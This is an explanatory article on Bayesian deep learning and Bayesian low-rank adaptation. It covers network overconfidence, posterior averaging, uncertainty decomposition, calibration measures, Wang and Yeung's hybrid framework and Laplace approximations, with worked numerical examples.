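# Bayesian deep learning and Bayesian low-rank adaptation: measuring uncertainty in neural networks

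## What it means for a neural network to be uncertain

Bayesian deep learning is a family of methods that put a probability distribution over a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Ordinary training settles on a single value for each weight. A Bayesian method considers many sets of values and counts most heavily those that fit the training data well and seemed plausible beforehand. When these sets give different answers for the same input, the disagreement suggests that the training data do not determine the answer. Bayesian low-rank adaptation applies this idea to a small part of a large model, the thin matrices that engineers add when they fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task). Both approaches need more computing than ordinary training and prediction, so users need to know when they identify unreliable outputs better than methods that need less computing.

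### High confidence on little evidence

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. The network's last layer computes one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of these values over all labels. A language model does the same when it picks the next word of a text or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The highest probability usually serves as the model's confidence.

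*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes training as a search for the one set of weights with the smallest average error on the training examples. An algorithm changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a point estimate, a single fixed set of weights. After training, the softmax uses only the network's scores, which don't separately record how many examples similar to the input were in the training data.

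A neural network can be confident and wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83.14% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 87.63%. The format of the output adds to the problem. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that has learned from pictures of cats and dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. The network's two probabilities still have to add up to one, and it has no output for "neither".

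In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured how confident a network is on images that fit none of its classes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and then showed it photographs of house numbers. Its top probability averaged 0.800 on the house numbers, compared with 0.949 on CIFAR-10's test images. The drop in confidence has some value as a warning, but a confidence cutoff low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

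Hein and his co-authors also proved that this overconfidence has a structural cause. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays inside one region. There the scores grow in proportion to the multiplier, which widens the gap between the top score and the others, so the softmax pushes the top probability towards 1. The theorem requires only the weak condition that no two labels share the same linear part within a region. It doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Still, when they scaled up random noise, a median factor of 8.1 was enough to bring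 the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence.

### A distribution over the weights

The Bayesian remedy starts from the observation that the training data rarely single out one set of weights. Write θ for all the weights together and D for the training data. Bayes' theorem then reads

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over the weights before the data come in. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed data if the weights were θ. The posterior, p(θ | D), is the distribution over the weights after the data have come in. Since p(D) is the same for every θ, people often leave it out and write p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ), where ∝ means "proportional to". A set of weights has high posterior probability if it makes the observed data likely and was plausible under the prior.

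Computing p(D) would mean adding up prior times likelihood over every possible setting of millions or billions of weights. *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024), which argues for wider use of Bayesian deep learning, concedes that exact inference typically takes too much computation. Everyone who works at this scale therefore approximates the posterior.

To make a prediction for a new input x, the Bayesian method averages over the posterior:

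p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ).

This is the posterior predictive, or Bayesian model average. The integral has no exact solution for a neural network, so one draws S sets of weights θ₁, …, θ_S from the (approximate) posterior, runs the input through each network and averages the probabilities. If three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the prediction is 0.6.

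*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) treats ordinary training as a crude special case of Bayesian averaging, in which the whole posterior collapses onto one point. Averaging makes little difference if the data determine the weights closely, because a single point then approximates the posterior well. It also makes little difference if the posterior is wide but all the networks in it compute nearly the same function. Wilson and Izmailov argue that large networks usually meet neither condition, because the data leave many weight settings that fit about equally well but behave differently on new inputs.

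Averaging also changes predictions far from the training data. Two networks that fit the same examples can disagree at a distant input. If one is nearly certain of "frog" and the other of "truck", their average is close to an even split. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows mathematically that a Gaussian distribution over the weights corrects the overconfidence of ReLU classifiers far from the training data, and that a simplistic version that takes little computation is enough.

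The same three researchers soon limited their claim. Being "a bit Bayesian" prevents extreme confidence far from the data, but it doesn't guarantee that confidence there is low enough. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), they observed that the variance of a Bayesian ReLU network's output grows with the square of the distance from the data. The standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to distance, as do the scores. The ratio of score to standard deviation levels off instead of shrinking to zero, so the network can remain overconfident however far away the input is. Their fix adds a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation eventually far exceeds the scores and the prediction becomes maximally uncertain.

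### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

A probability of one half can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. The uncertainty about "kichwa" is epistemic because it comes from limited data or knowledge, and more of either could reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty in a neural network appears as disagreement among networks sampled from its posterior.

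The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when each point has only one measurement, so that no number of extra examples would separate them. Adding a second measurement per point removes the overlap, so the uncertainty was irreducible only while the problem stayed the same. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the more general point that what counts as reducible depends on how one defines knowledge. Usage also differs between fields. *Machine Learning* (2025) compares the vocabulary of physicists with that of machine-learning researchers, and notes that machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic" to mean the uncertainty in a model's parameters after training. Bayesian deep learning follows this narrower usage.

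With a posterior in hand, one can put numbers on the two kinds. The tool is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The entropy of the posterior predictive splits exactly into two terms:

H[p(y | x, D)] = E_θ[ H[p(y | x, θ)] ] + I(y; θ | x, D).

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The expected entropy, E_θ[H], is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, and people interpret it as the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is the number of bits one would learn about the answer, on average, from finding out which of the plausible networks is right. It measures epistemic uncertainty and can never be negative, because the entropy of an average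 of distributions is at least the average of their entropies.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the posterior consists of two equally likely networks, one predicting (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If both networks predicted (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero because knowing which network is right would not change the prediction.

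| The two networks' outputs | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Anyone who sees only the averaged prediction cannot tell these situations apart. Collecting more training examples should help where the networks' predictions differ, but probably won't help where they all give the possible answers roughly equal probability.

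The arithmetic is exact, but the labels on the two terms can mislead. If every sampled network answers the "kichwa" question with (0.5, 0.5) because none of them learned any Swahili, the mutual information is zero and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, although a dictionary would remove it. The epistemic term measures only how much the sampled networks disagree, and they may all lack the same knowledge. A posterior that is too narrow will also understate this term, because its samples disagree too little. A posterior over weights takes the network's design as given, so sampling from it cannot reveal that the design is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count doubt about the right type of model as epistemic too, and Gawlikowski and colleagues list errors in the network's structure among their five main causes of uncertainty.

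### Checking stated probabilities against outcomes

Whatever produces the probabilities, one can test them against what actually happens. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a standard summary of the mismatch, the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps according to how many predictions each bin holds:

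ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|.

Suppose a classifier answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers with confidence 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right, a gap of 0.10. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6, and 26 of those (65%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but these errors don't cancel because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap.

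A classifier can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The classifier above got 74 of its 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.74, its ECE would be exactly zero, but its right and wrong answers would all have the same confidence.

It is harder to achieve a good negative log-likelihood (NLL) in this way. NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over examples (Guo and colleagues use the sum, which ranks models identically on a given test set). With natural logarithms, the loss on an example is 0.11 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. A few confident mistakes can therefore spoil the score of a model that is usually right. Only the true probabilities achieve the lowest possible expected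 NLL.

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were badly overconfident, and they traced this partly to training. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the NLL by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, and the resulting overconfidence carries over to new examples that the network gets wrong. They also popularised temperature scaling, a correction that takes very little compute. It divides all of a trained model's scores by a single number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise NLL on validation examples held back from training. With two labels whose scores are 4 and 0, the top probability is 0.98 without scaling and 0.88 at T = 2. The order of the labels doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE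 of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Any Bayesian method has to compete with fitting one number, which takes a fraction of a second and adds almost no computation to a prediction. For someone who only wants better average calibration on familiar data, a posterior over the weights is a roundabout way to get it.

Temperature scaling has limits, and a posterior might be worth the extra computation where it falls short. Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test examples come from the same source as the training data. When the inputs shift, a value of T chosen on the old ones may no longer fit. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison of methods in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as test data moved away from training data. Dividing by a constant also can't stop the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues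 described, because scores that grow without limit still do so after the division. With two labels, temperature scaling raises or lowers confidence in all answers together and never changes which of two answers ranks as more doubtful. A Bayesian average can change that ranking because it lowers confidence most where the sampled networks disagree. Anyone who wants to send only the doubtful answers to a human needs that ranking.

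### Low-rank adaptation

Large language models make the calculation of a posterior much harder, simply because they have so many weights. They are also rarely trained from scratch for one job. A company pretrains a model on a vast body of text, and others fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for their own task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, makes the fine-tuning cheap. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction:

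W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8. The pair of matrices A and B is the adapter, and the number 8 is its rank. The input, a list of 4,096 numbers, is multiplied by W₀ as before. In parallel, A reduces the input to 8 numbers and B expands these to 4,096 again. The layer multiplies this correction by a fixed scaling constant and adds it to the result from W₀. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

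*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of adapter weights as the rank times the sum of the layer's input and output sizes. With a rank of 8 and input and output sizes of 4,096, the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, 1/256 of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA is based on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task takes only a simple change to its weights. Hu and colleagues found support for this in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, where a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

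Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate while making its probabilities worse. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report this in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* for a small training set from Winogrande, a test in which the model picks one of two words to complete a sentence. Ordinary LoRA raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0%, but the NLL worsened from 1.656 to 2.614. Giving each word a probability of 50% every time would have produced an NLL of 0.69. If the correct answers added almost nothing to the NLL, each wrong one must have added about 11 on average, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000 on the right word. The same procedure improved both measures on a task about the output of logic circuits, raising accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2% and lowering the NLL from 2.007 to 0.294.

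Bayesian low-rank adaptation replaces the single learned adapter with a distribution over adapters. The theorem and the averaging are the same as before, except that θ now stands for the entries of A and B (some methods treat only one of the two matrices as random) and D for the fine-tuning data. Samplawski and colleagues average over ten sampled adapters. With standard LoRA, an engineer can fold the single adapter into W₀ after training, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Averaging over ten adapters loses this advantage because it requires ten passes through the model.

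Modeling uncertainty only in the adapter weights makes the problem much smaller. A Gaussian distribution that records how every pair of weights varies together needs about d²/2 numbers for d weights. That is about 140 trillion for the 16.8 million weights of the full layer, but about 2.1 billion for the 65,536 adapter weights. The smaller number is still inconvenient across all the layers of a model, but moderate simplifications make it manageable. Fine-tuning datasets also tend to be small, as Papamarkou and colleagues point out. With few examples, the data leave more of the adapter undetermined, which is when averaging over plausible weights can help.

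Working with the smaller problem means keeping the pretrained weights W₀ fixed. Samplawski and colleagues describe the method as still capturing uncertainty in the full weight space, and in one sense it does, since each sampled BA can change every entry of W. But the changes are low-rank, and their spread depends on the prior over the adapter and on the fine-tuning data. The distribution doesn't represent uncertainty about W₀ itself. If the model learned something false in pretraining that the fine-tuning examples don't address, every sampled network has the same error in its frozen weights, and the networks may largely agree on the same wrong answer.

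## What surveys count as Bayesian deep learning

Most researchers use "Bayesian deep learning" to mean Bayesian inference over a network's weights, but *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang and Yeung, 2016) uses it for systems in which a neural network handles perception and another kind of model handles reasoning. Such a system may have a single value for each weight rather than a distribution. A literature search will return both kinds of work, and a good result for one is not evidence for the other.

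### A neural network joined to a graphical model

Wang and Yeung take medical diagnosis as an example. A doctor has to see the symptoms, perhaps on a scan, and then work out how they relate and which disease would explain them. Neural networks are good at the first task. For the second, Wang and Yeung prefer a probabilistic graphical model, a diagram whose nodes are random variables and whose links are probabilistic dependencies between them. They also want each part to help the other. For example, a doctor who can't tell whether a dark spot on a scan is a tumour may be able to decide after inferring the likely disease from the other evidence.

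A model in this framework has a perception component, which is a neural network written in probabilistic form, and a task-specific component, which is a graphical model of whatever the user wants to infer. The perception variables Ωp include the network's weights and units. The hinge variables Ωh belong to the graphical model but connect directly to the network, and the task variables Ωt are the rest of the graphical model. If the links run from the network to the hinge variables, the joint distribution of everything is

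p(Ωp, Ωh, Ωt) = p(Ωp) p(Ωh | Ωp) p(Ωt | Ωh).

The task variables therefore depend on the network only through the hinge variables. The links can also run from the hinge variables to the network, in which case the graphical model constrains what the network learns. *A Survey on Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang and Yeung, 2020) associates the first arrangement with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and the second with unsupervised learning.

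The framework can represent uncertainty about the network's parameters, about the graphical model's parameters and about the exchange of information between the two components. The third kind does not arise in a network used alone. If a hinge variable follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the network's output, the variance determines how far the variable tends to deviate from that output. A designer can fix the variance at zero, choose a positive value by hand or let the model learn it. Training the two components separately is equivalent to fixing it at zero.

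### A recommender for articles

The most fully worked example is collaborative deep learning, a recommender system tested on citeulike-a, a dataset of users' personal article libraries. The system receives every article's word counts and part of the record of which users saved which articles, and has to predict the rest of the record.

The perception component is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. During training it receives damaged word counts, for example with 30% of the entries set to zero, and learns to restore the originals. Its narrow middle layer forces it to compress each article into a short list of numbers, the encoding. The task-specific component gives each user i a list of numbers uᵢ and each article j a list vⱼ. It predicts the user's interest in the article as the dot product uᵢ·vⱼ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The lists vⱼ are the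 hinge variables. Each equals the article's encoding plus a random offset with variance 1/λᵥ, so a large λᵥ keeps vⱼ close to the encoding.

Training minimises

Σ (Cᵢⱼ/2)(Rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + (λᵥ/2) Σ ‖vⱼ − encodingⱼ‖² + (λₙ/2) Σ ‖reconstructionⱼ − word countsⱼ‖²,

plus penalties on large weights and large user lists. Rᵢⱼ is 1 if user i saved article j and 0 otherwise, and Cᵢⱼ gives saved and unsaved pairs different importance. The first sum rewards correct predictions about users. The second keeps each article's list near its encoding, and the third keeps the encoding faithful to the text.

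A simplified case shows how the text informs the recommendations. Let every list contain a single number, let every user's number be 1, and count only the n users who saved the article, each with importance 1. The best value for the article is then

v = (n + λᵥ × encoding) / (n + λᵥ).

With an encoding of 0.2 and λᵥ = 10, an article that nobody has saved gets v = 0.2, which comes entirely from its text. After ten users save it, v is 12/20 = 0.6, and after ninety it is 92/100 = 0.92. The text matters most for new articles, and users' choices gradually outweigh it as more people save the article.

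Information also flows from the users to the network. The second sum depends on the encoding as well as on v, so when v is 0.6 and the encoding is 0.2, training adjusts the network's weights to raise the encoding. Because the same weights encode every article, the adjustment also changes the encodings of other articles with similar words, including those nobody has saved yet.

The designers tested the model without this two-way exchange. If λₙ is vastly larger than λᵥ, the network learns from the text alone. If λₙ is vastly smaller, the network no longer has to reconstruct the text. Wang and Yeung report that predictions were much worse at both extremes. They also compare the methods' recall on citeulike-a, meaning the share of a user's relevant articles that appear in a list of 300 recommendations. Collaborative deep learning reached 31.06%. Collaborative topic regression, which analyses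 the text with a topic model instead of a neural network, reached 22.11%, and DeepMusic, which couples a neural network to the ratings more loosely, reached 12.32%.

These figures measure ranking and don't show whether the system can identify its own poor recommendations. In another experiment, more relevant to uncertainty, a version with a variance set by hand did significantly better than one with the variance fixed at zero. Wang and Yeung conclude that modelling the uncertainty between the components is essential. But at zero variance an article's list has to equal its encoding exactly, so users' choices can change the list only by changing the whole network. The improvement may come from removing this restriction rather than from representing uncertainty.

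In a second system, the relational stacked denoising autoencoder, the links run the other way. It suggests tags for films, and its hinge variables encode which films are related. A penalty makes these variables more similar for related films, and the variables in turn shape the autoencoder's encodings. With 300 suggested tags, recall was 24.86%, against 23.45% for an autoencoder without the relations, so the graphical model helped much less than in the first system.

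### One framework inside the other

In much of this programme, "Bayesian" refers to how the designers specified a model, even if they computed only a point estimate from it. Collaborative deep learning has priors and a joint distribution over all its variables, but its designers fitted it by maximum a posteriori estimation, which finds the single most probable setting, because a full posterior would have taken too much computation. The trained system therefore has one set of weights, rather than a collection of plausible networks whose disagreement could reveal a doubtful recommendation. Five of the eight models in Wang and Yeung's 2016 summary use this kind of fit. Wang and Yeung acknowledge that it gives only point estimates and that accounting for uncertainty requires variational inference or sampling. A sampled version of collaborative deep learning does exist.

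In 2016, Wang and Yeung used "Bayesian neural network" for a network with a distribution over its weights and "Bayesian deep learning" for a model with both a perception component and a task-specific component. By 2020, they presented their framework as the more general one, since a model with only the perception component is equivalent to a Bayesian neural network. They acknowledge that other researchers use "Bayesian deep learning" for Bayesian neural networks alone.

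This makes the more common meaning a special case of theirs, at least on paper. In practice, the perception components differ in which quantities they treat as random. In a variational autoencoder, only the output of the middle layer has a distribution. A natural-parameter network gives every weight a distribution and computes how means and variances pass through each layer. If a weight has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.25, and the input is exactly 2, the product has a mean of 6 and a variance of 2² × 0.25 = 1. The natural-parameter network therefore represents uncertainty about its weights, which a variational autoencoder with fixed weights does not. Testing whether this uncertainty helps identify unreliable outputs requires models that represent it.

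### Distributions over weights since the 1990s

The weight-space programme is the older of the two. Hao Wang, interviewed in Synced's *A look at The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), dates it to the 1990s and names Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, John Denker and Yann LeCun, Radford Neal, and David MacKay as notable early contributors. MacKay used the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. Hinton and van Camp used an early form of variational inference, fitting a simple distribution over the weights by optimisation. Neal drew samples from the posterior. Arbel and colleagues still sort the main methods of inference into these three families.

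The early methods did not spread, which Wang and Yeung attribute to the amount of computation involved. The full Laplace approximation needs a matrix that records the curvature of the loss for every pair of weights, so doubling the number of weights quadruples the size of the matrix. Wang and Yeung wanted the computation needed for learning to grow only in proportion to the number of weights, and they judged the Laplace approximation unrealistic for their perception components. Their judgement concerned whole networks and the full matrix. An adapter has far fewer weights, and there are versions of the matrix that need less computation.

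Arbel and colleagues date the current period of rapid progress in ordinary deep learning to 2012, when a convolutional network trained on graphics processors did exceptionally well on ImageNet, a large image-recognition task. Wang and Yeung date the start of their own broader programme to around 2014. Work on distributions over weights also picked up, helped by approximations that needed less computation. In the interview with Synced, Wang says the early work was also hindered by a lack of publicly available software, which packages such as Edward had begun to remedy.

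### Where the boundary runs

Anyone surveying Bayesian deep learning has to decide whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. An engineer makes a deep ensemble by training the same network several times from different random starts and averaging the predictions, without writing down a prior or computing a posterior. Gawlikowski and colleagues (2021) group methods of estimating uncertainty into four kinds: single deterministic networks, Bayesian neural networks, ensembles, and test-time augmentation (running several altered copies of one input through a network and comparing the outputs). They therefore classify ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods.

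Andrew Gordon Wilson takes the opposite view in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, the paper that prompted the interview. He argues that deep ensembles are approximate Bayesian averages, and that researchers have mistaken them for competitors of Bayesian methods. In his view, the distinguishing property of a Bayesian method is that it averages over many settings of the weights, as an ensemble does, instead of optimising one. He gives the prior and Bayes' rule a lesser role.

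Wang mostly agrees, but he told Synced that ensembles and Bayesian neural networks differ in two ways. Ensemble members train separately, while a Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over networks directly. An ensemble also weights its members equally, while Bayesian averaging weights each network by its posterior probability. A method that samples from the posterior can still take a plain average, because it draws the more probable networks more often. The second difference is more serious for Wilson's argument because random starts produce varied networks that all fit the data, but the procedure doesn't make them appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

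The classification affects how readers interpret an experiment. Suppose a deep ensemble finds more of a classifier's mistakes than variational inference does. Under the 2021 survey's grouping, a non-Bayesian method has outperformed a Bayesian one. Wilson's definition treats both methods as approximations to the Bayesian average, so the same result supports averaging over weights. Either way, the ensemble worked better but required training several networks. It is therefore safer to compare named methods than to ask whether "Bayesian" methods performed better.

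The primer by Arbel and colleagues puts ensembles in a chapter called "To be Bayesian or not to be?", under the connections between Bayesian and frequentist methods. (Frequentist methods treat the weights as fixed unknown numbers and put no distribution on them.) The primer also separates the choice of a prior from the choice of an inference method. A designer can state a prior over the weights, such as a Gaussian centred on zero for each one, or consider the prior this implies over the outputs of the network's units. The second view matters because people seldom have beliefs about an individual weight but may well expect similar inputs to get similar answers.

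Priors also appear in ordinary training. The logarithm of a Gaussian prior is, apart from a constant, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Engineers have long used this penalty, called weight decay, and Collaborative deep learning includes it too. A network trained with weight decay can therefore have the same prior as a Bayesian neural network and differ only in keeping a single point of the posterior.

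Arbel and colleagues consider modelling priors a critical part of Bayesian neural networks. They note that a 2020 review by Goan and Fookes concentrates on inference algorithms and does not cover priors comprehensively, while a 2022 review by Fortuin examines priors closely, in both variational autoencoders and Bayesian neural networks. Fortuin's selection spans both programmes, because a variational autoencoder can have a prior on its middle layer and none on its weights.

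According to the primer, Bayesian methods for deep learning often need much more computing, and they need better approximations. It treats several other matters as open to debate. One is the "cold posterior", a posterior made sharper than Bayes' theorem prescribes. Another is whether the marginal likelihood, the p(D) of Bayes' theorem, is a good guide to how a model will do on new data. A model can make its training data probable under the prior and still predict new data badly. The primer also discusses how to check a posterior by frequentist standards and which datasets and measures make a fair benchmark.

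The survey's table of contents has no heading for models that combine a neural network with a graphical model, for adapters, or for fine-tuning language models. The survey is still relevant to adapters, because putting a distribution over an adapter's entries involves the same choice of prior and the same three families of inference.

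## Approximating a distribution over all the weights

Every method of putting a distribution over a network's weights has to get around the integral in the denominator of Bayes' theorem:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

For a single weight, a computer can calculate this by brute force, evaluating prior times likelihood at, for example, 100 values. At 100 values per weight, two weights need 10,000 evaluations and ten need 10²⁰, and each evaluation runs the network on the whole training set. The calculation can't be solved with algebra either, because a deep network's output is a highly nonlinear function of its weights, as Arbel and colleagues note.

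The posterior is also hard to approximate because the training loss has many separate low points, many of them about equally good. Some of these represent the same function, since swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 100 units can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ such ways. Other low points correspond to networks that behave differently on new inputs. With limited computing, a method can describe the region around one solution carefully or several solutions roughly, and the methods below differ mainly in this choice.

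### A Gaussian from the curvature of the loss

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. If the training loss L(θ) includes weight decay, it equals minus the logarithm of prior times likelihood, up to a constant. So e^(−L(θ)) is the posterior, apart from an unknown factor. Close to the trained weights θ̂, the loss looks like a bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂).

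H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂. There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at the minimum. Putting this expression into e^(−L(θ)) gives a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the data constrain the weights tightly and the Gaussian is narrow.

A model with one weight shows the whole procedure. Let the probability of label 1 be σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and let the prior on θ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. There are four training examples, all with x = 1. Three have label 1 and one has label 0. Apart from a constant, the loss is

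L(θ) = θ²/2 − 3 log σ(θ) − log(1 − σ(θ)).

Its slope is θ + 4σ(θ) − 3, which is zero at θ̂ = 0.505. At this weight, the model gives label 1 a probability of 0.624, lower than the observed share of 0.75 because the prior pulls the weight towards zero. The curvature there is 1 + 4 × 0.624 × 0.376 = 1.94, where the 1 comes from the prior and the rest from the data. The Laplace approximation is therefore a Gaussian with mean 0.505 and variance 1/1.94 = 0.516.

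For a new input x, the score θx has mean m = 0.505x and variance v = 0.516x². Averaging σ over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but the probit approximation comes close:

average probability ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) ).

At x = 10, the mean is 5.05 and the variance is 51.6, so the formula divides 5.05 by 4.61 and returns a probability of 0.749. The model has only one weight, so numerical integration can give the exact answer for comparison.

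| Input x | Trained weight alone | Laplace | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.617 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.754 | 0.766 |

With the trained weight alone, the prediction at x = 10 is almost certain, although it is based on four examples at x = 1 with conflicting labels. The Gaussian approximation stays within about 0.01 of the exact answer. Its confidence levels off near 0.75 and never falls to 0.5, the limitation Kristiadi and colleagues identified for ReLU networks.

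The probit formula divides the score by a number, as temperature scaling does, but its number depends on the input. In the example, it is 1.10 at x = 1 and 4.61 at x = 10. A Laplace approximation can therefore reduce confidence on unfamiliar inputs while leaving it almost unchanged on familiar ones.

The Gaussian also gives an estimate of p(D), which for d weights is e^(−L(θ̂)) (2π)^(d/2) √(det H⁻¹). In the example, the estimate is 0.0577 (with the prior's constant restored to the loss), and the exact value is 0.0585. Engineers can use the estimate to choose the prior's variance without holding back validation data.

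### Scaling the curvature to a deep network

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, review what it takes to do this for a real network. The first obstacle is that the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, and then no Gaussian matches it. The usual replacement is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix,

G = Σₙ Jₙᵀ Λₙ Jₙ.

Jₙ holds the derivatives of the network's scores with respect to its weights for training example n, and Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. In the logistic model, J is x and Λ is σ(1 − σ), so G is exactly the curvature computed earlier, 4 × 0.624 × 0.376. In a deep network, G leaves out the curvature of the network itself, which ensures that the curvature G gives is never negative in any direction. For the usual losses, G equals the Fisher matrix, which averages products of the gradients over labels drawn from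 the model's own predictions. The matrix to invert is G plus the prior's contribution, which is 1/γ² on the diagonal for a prior variance of γ².

G is still far too large. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer from the earlier example, the block of G has about 280 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or KFAC, replaces the block with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, A and B, which have 34 million entries in total. A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and B describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For the weight from input i to output k and the weight from input j to output l, KFAC approximates the entry of G as Aᵢⱼ × Bₖₗ. It ignores interactions between layers. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) uses this factorisation to apply the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights. Keeping only the diagonal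 of G is simpler, but Daxberger and colleagues found that it performed significantly worse than KFAC.

The obvious way to predict is to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw. This can work badly, because the Gauss-Newton matrix describes the curvature of a different model, the linearised network

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂).

Sampled weights that are reasonable for the linearised network may make the real network behave quite differently. Predicting with the linearised network as well avoids this problem. Its scores follow a Gaussian with mean f(x, θ̂) and covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights, so there is no need to sample weights. The logistic example made its predictions in this way.

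One can also restrict the distribution to the last layer's weights and keep the other weights fixed, as the software library released with *Laplace Redux* does by default. On already trained networks, this version usually did better than a Laplace approximation over all the weights, which tended to underfit. The result is convenient but odd, since in Bayesian theory one should average over everything uncertain.

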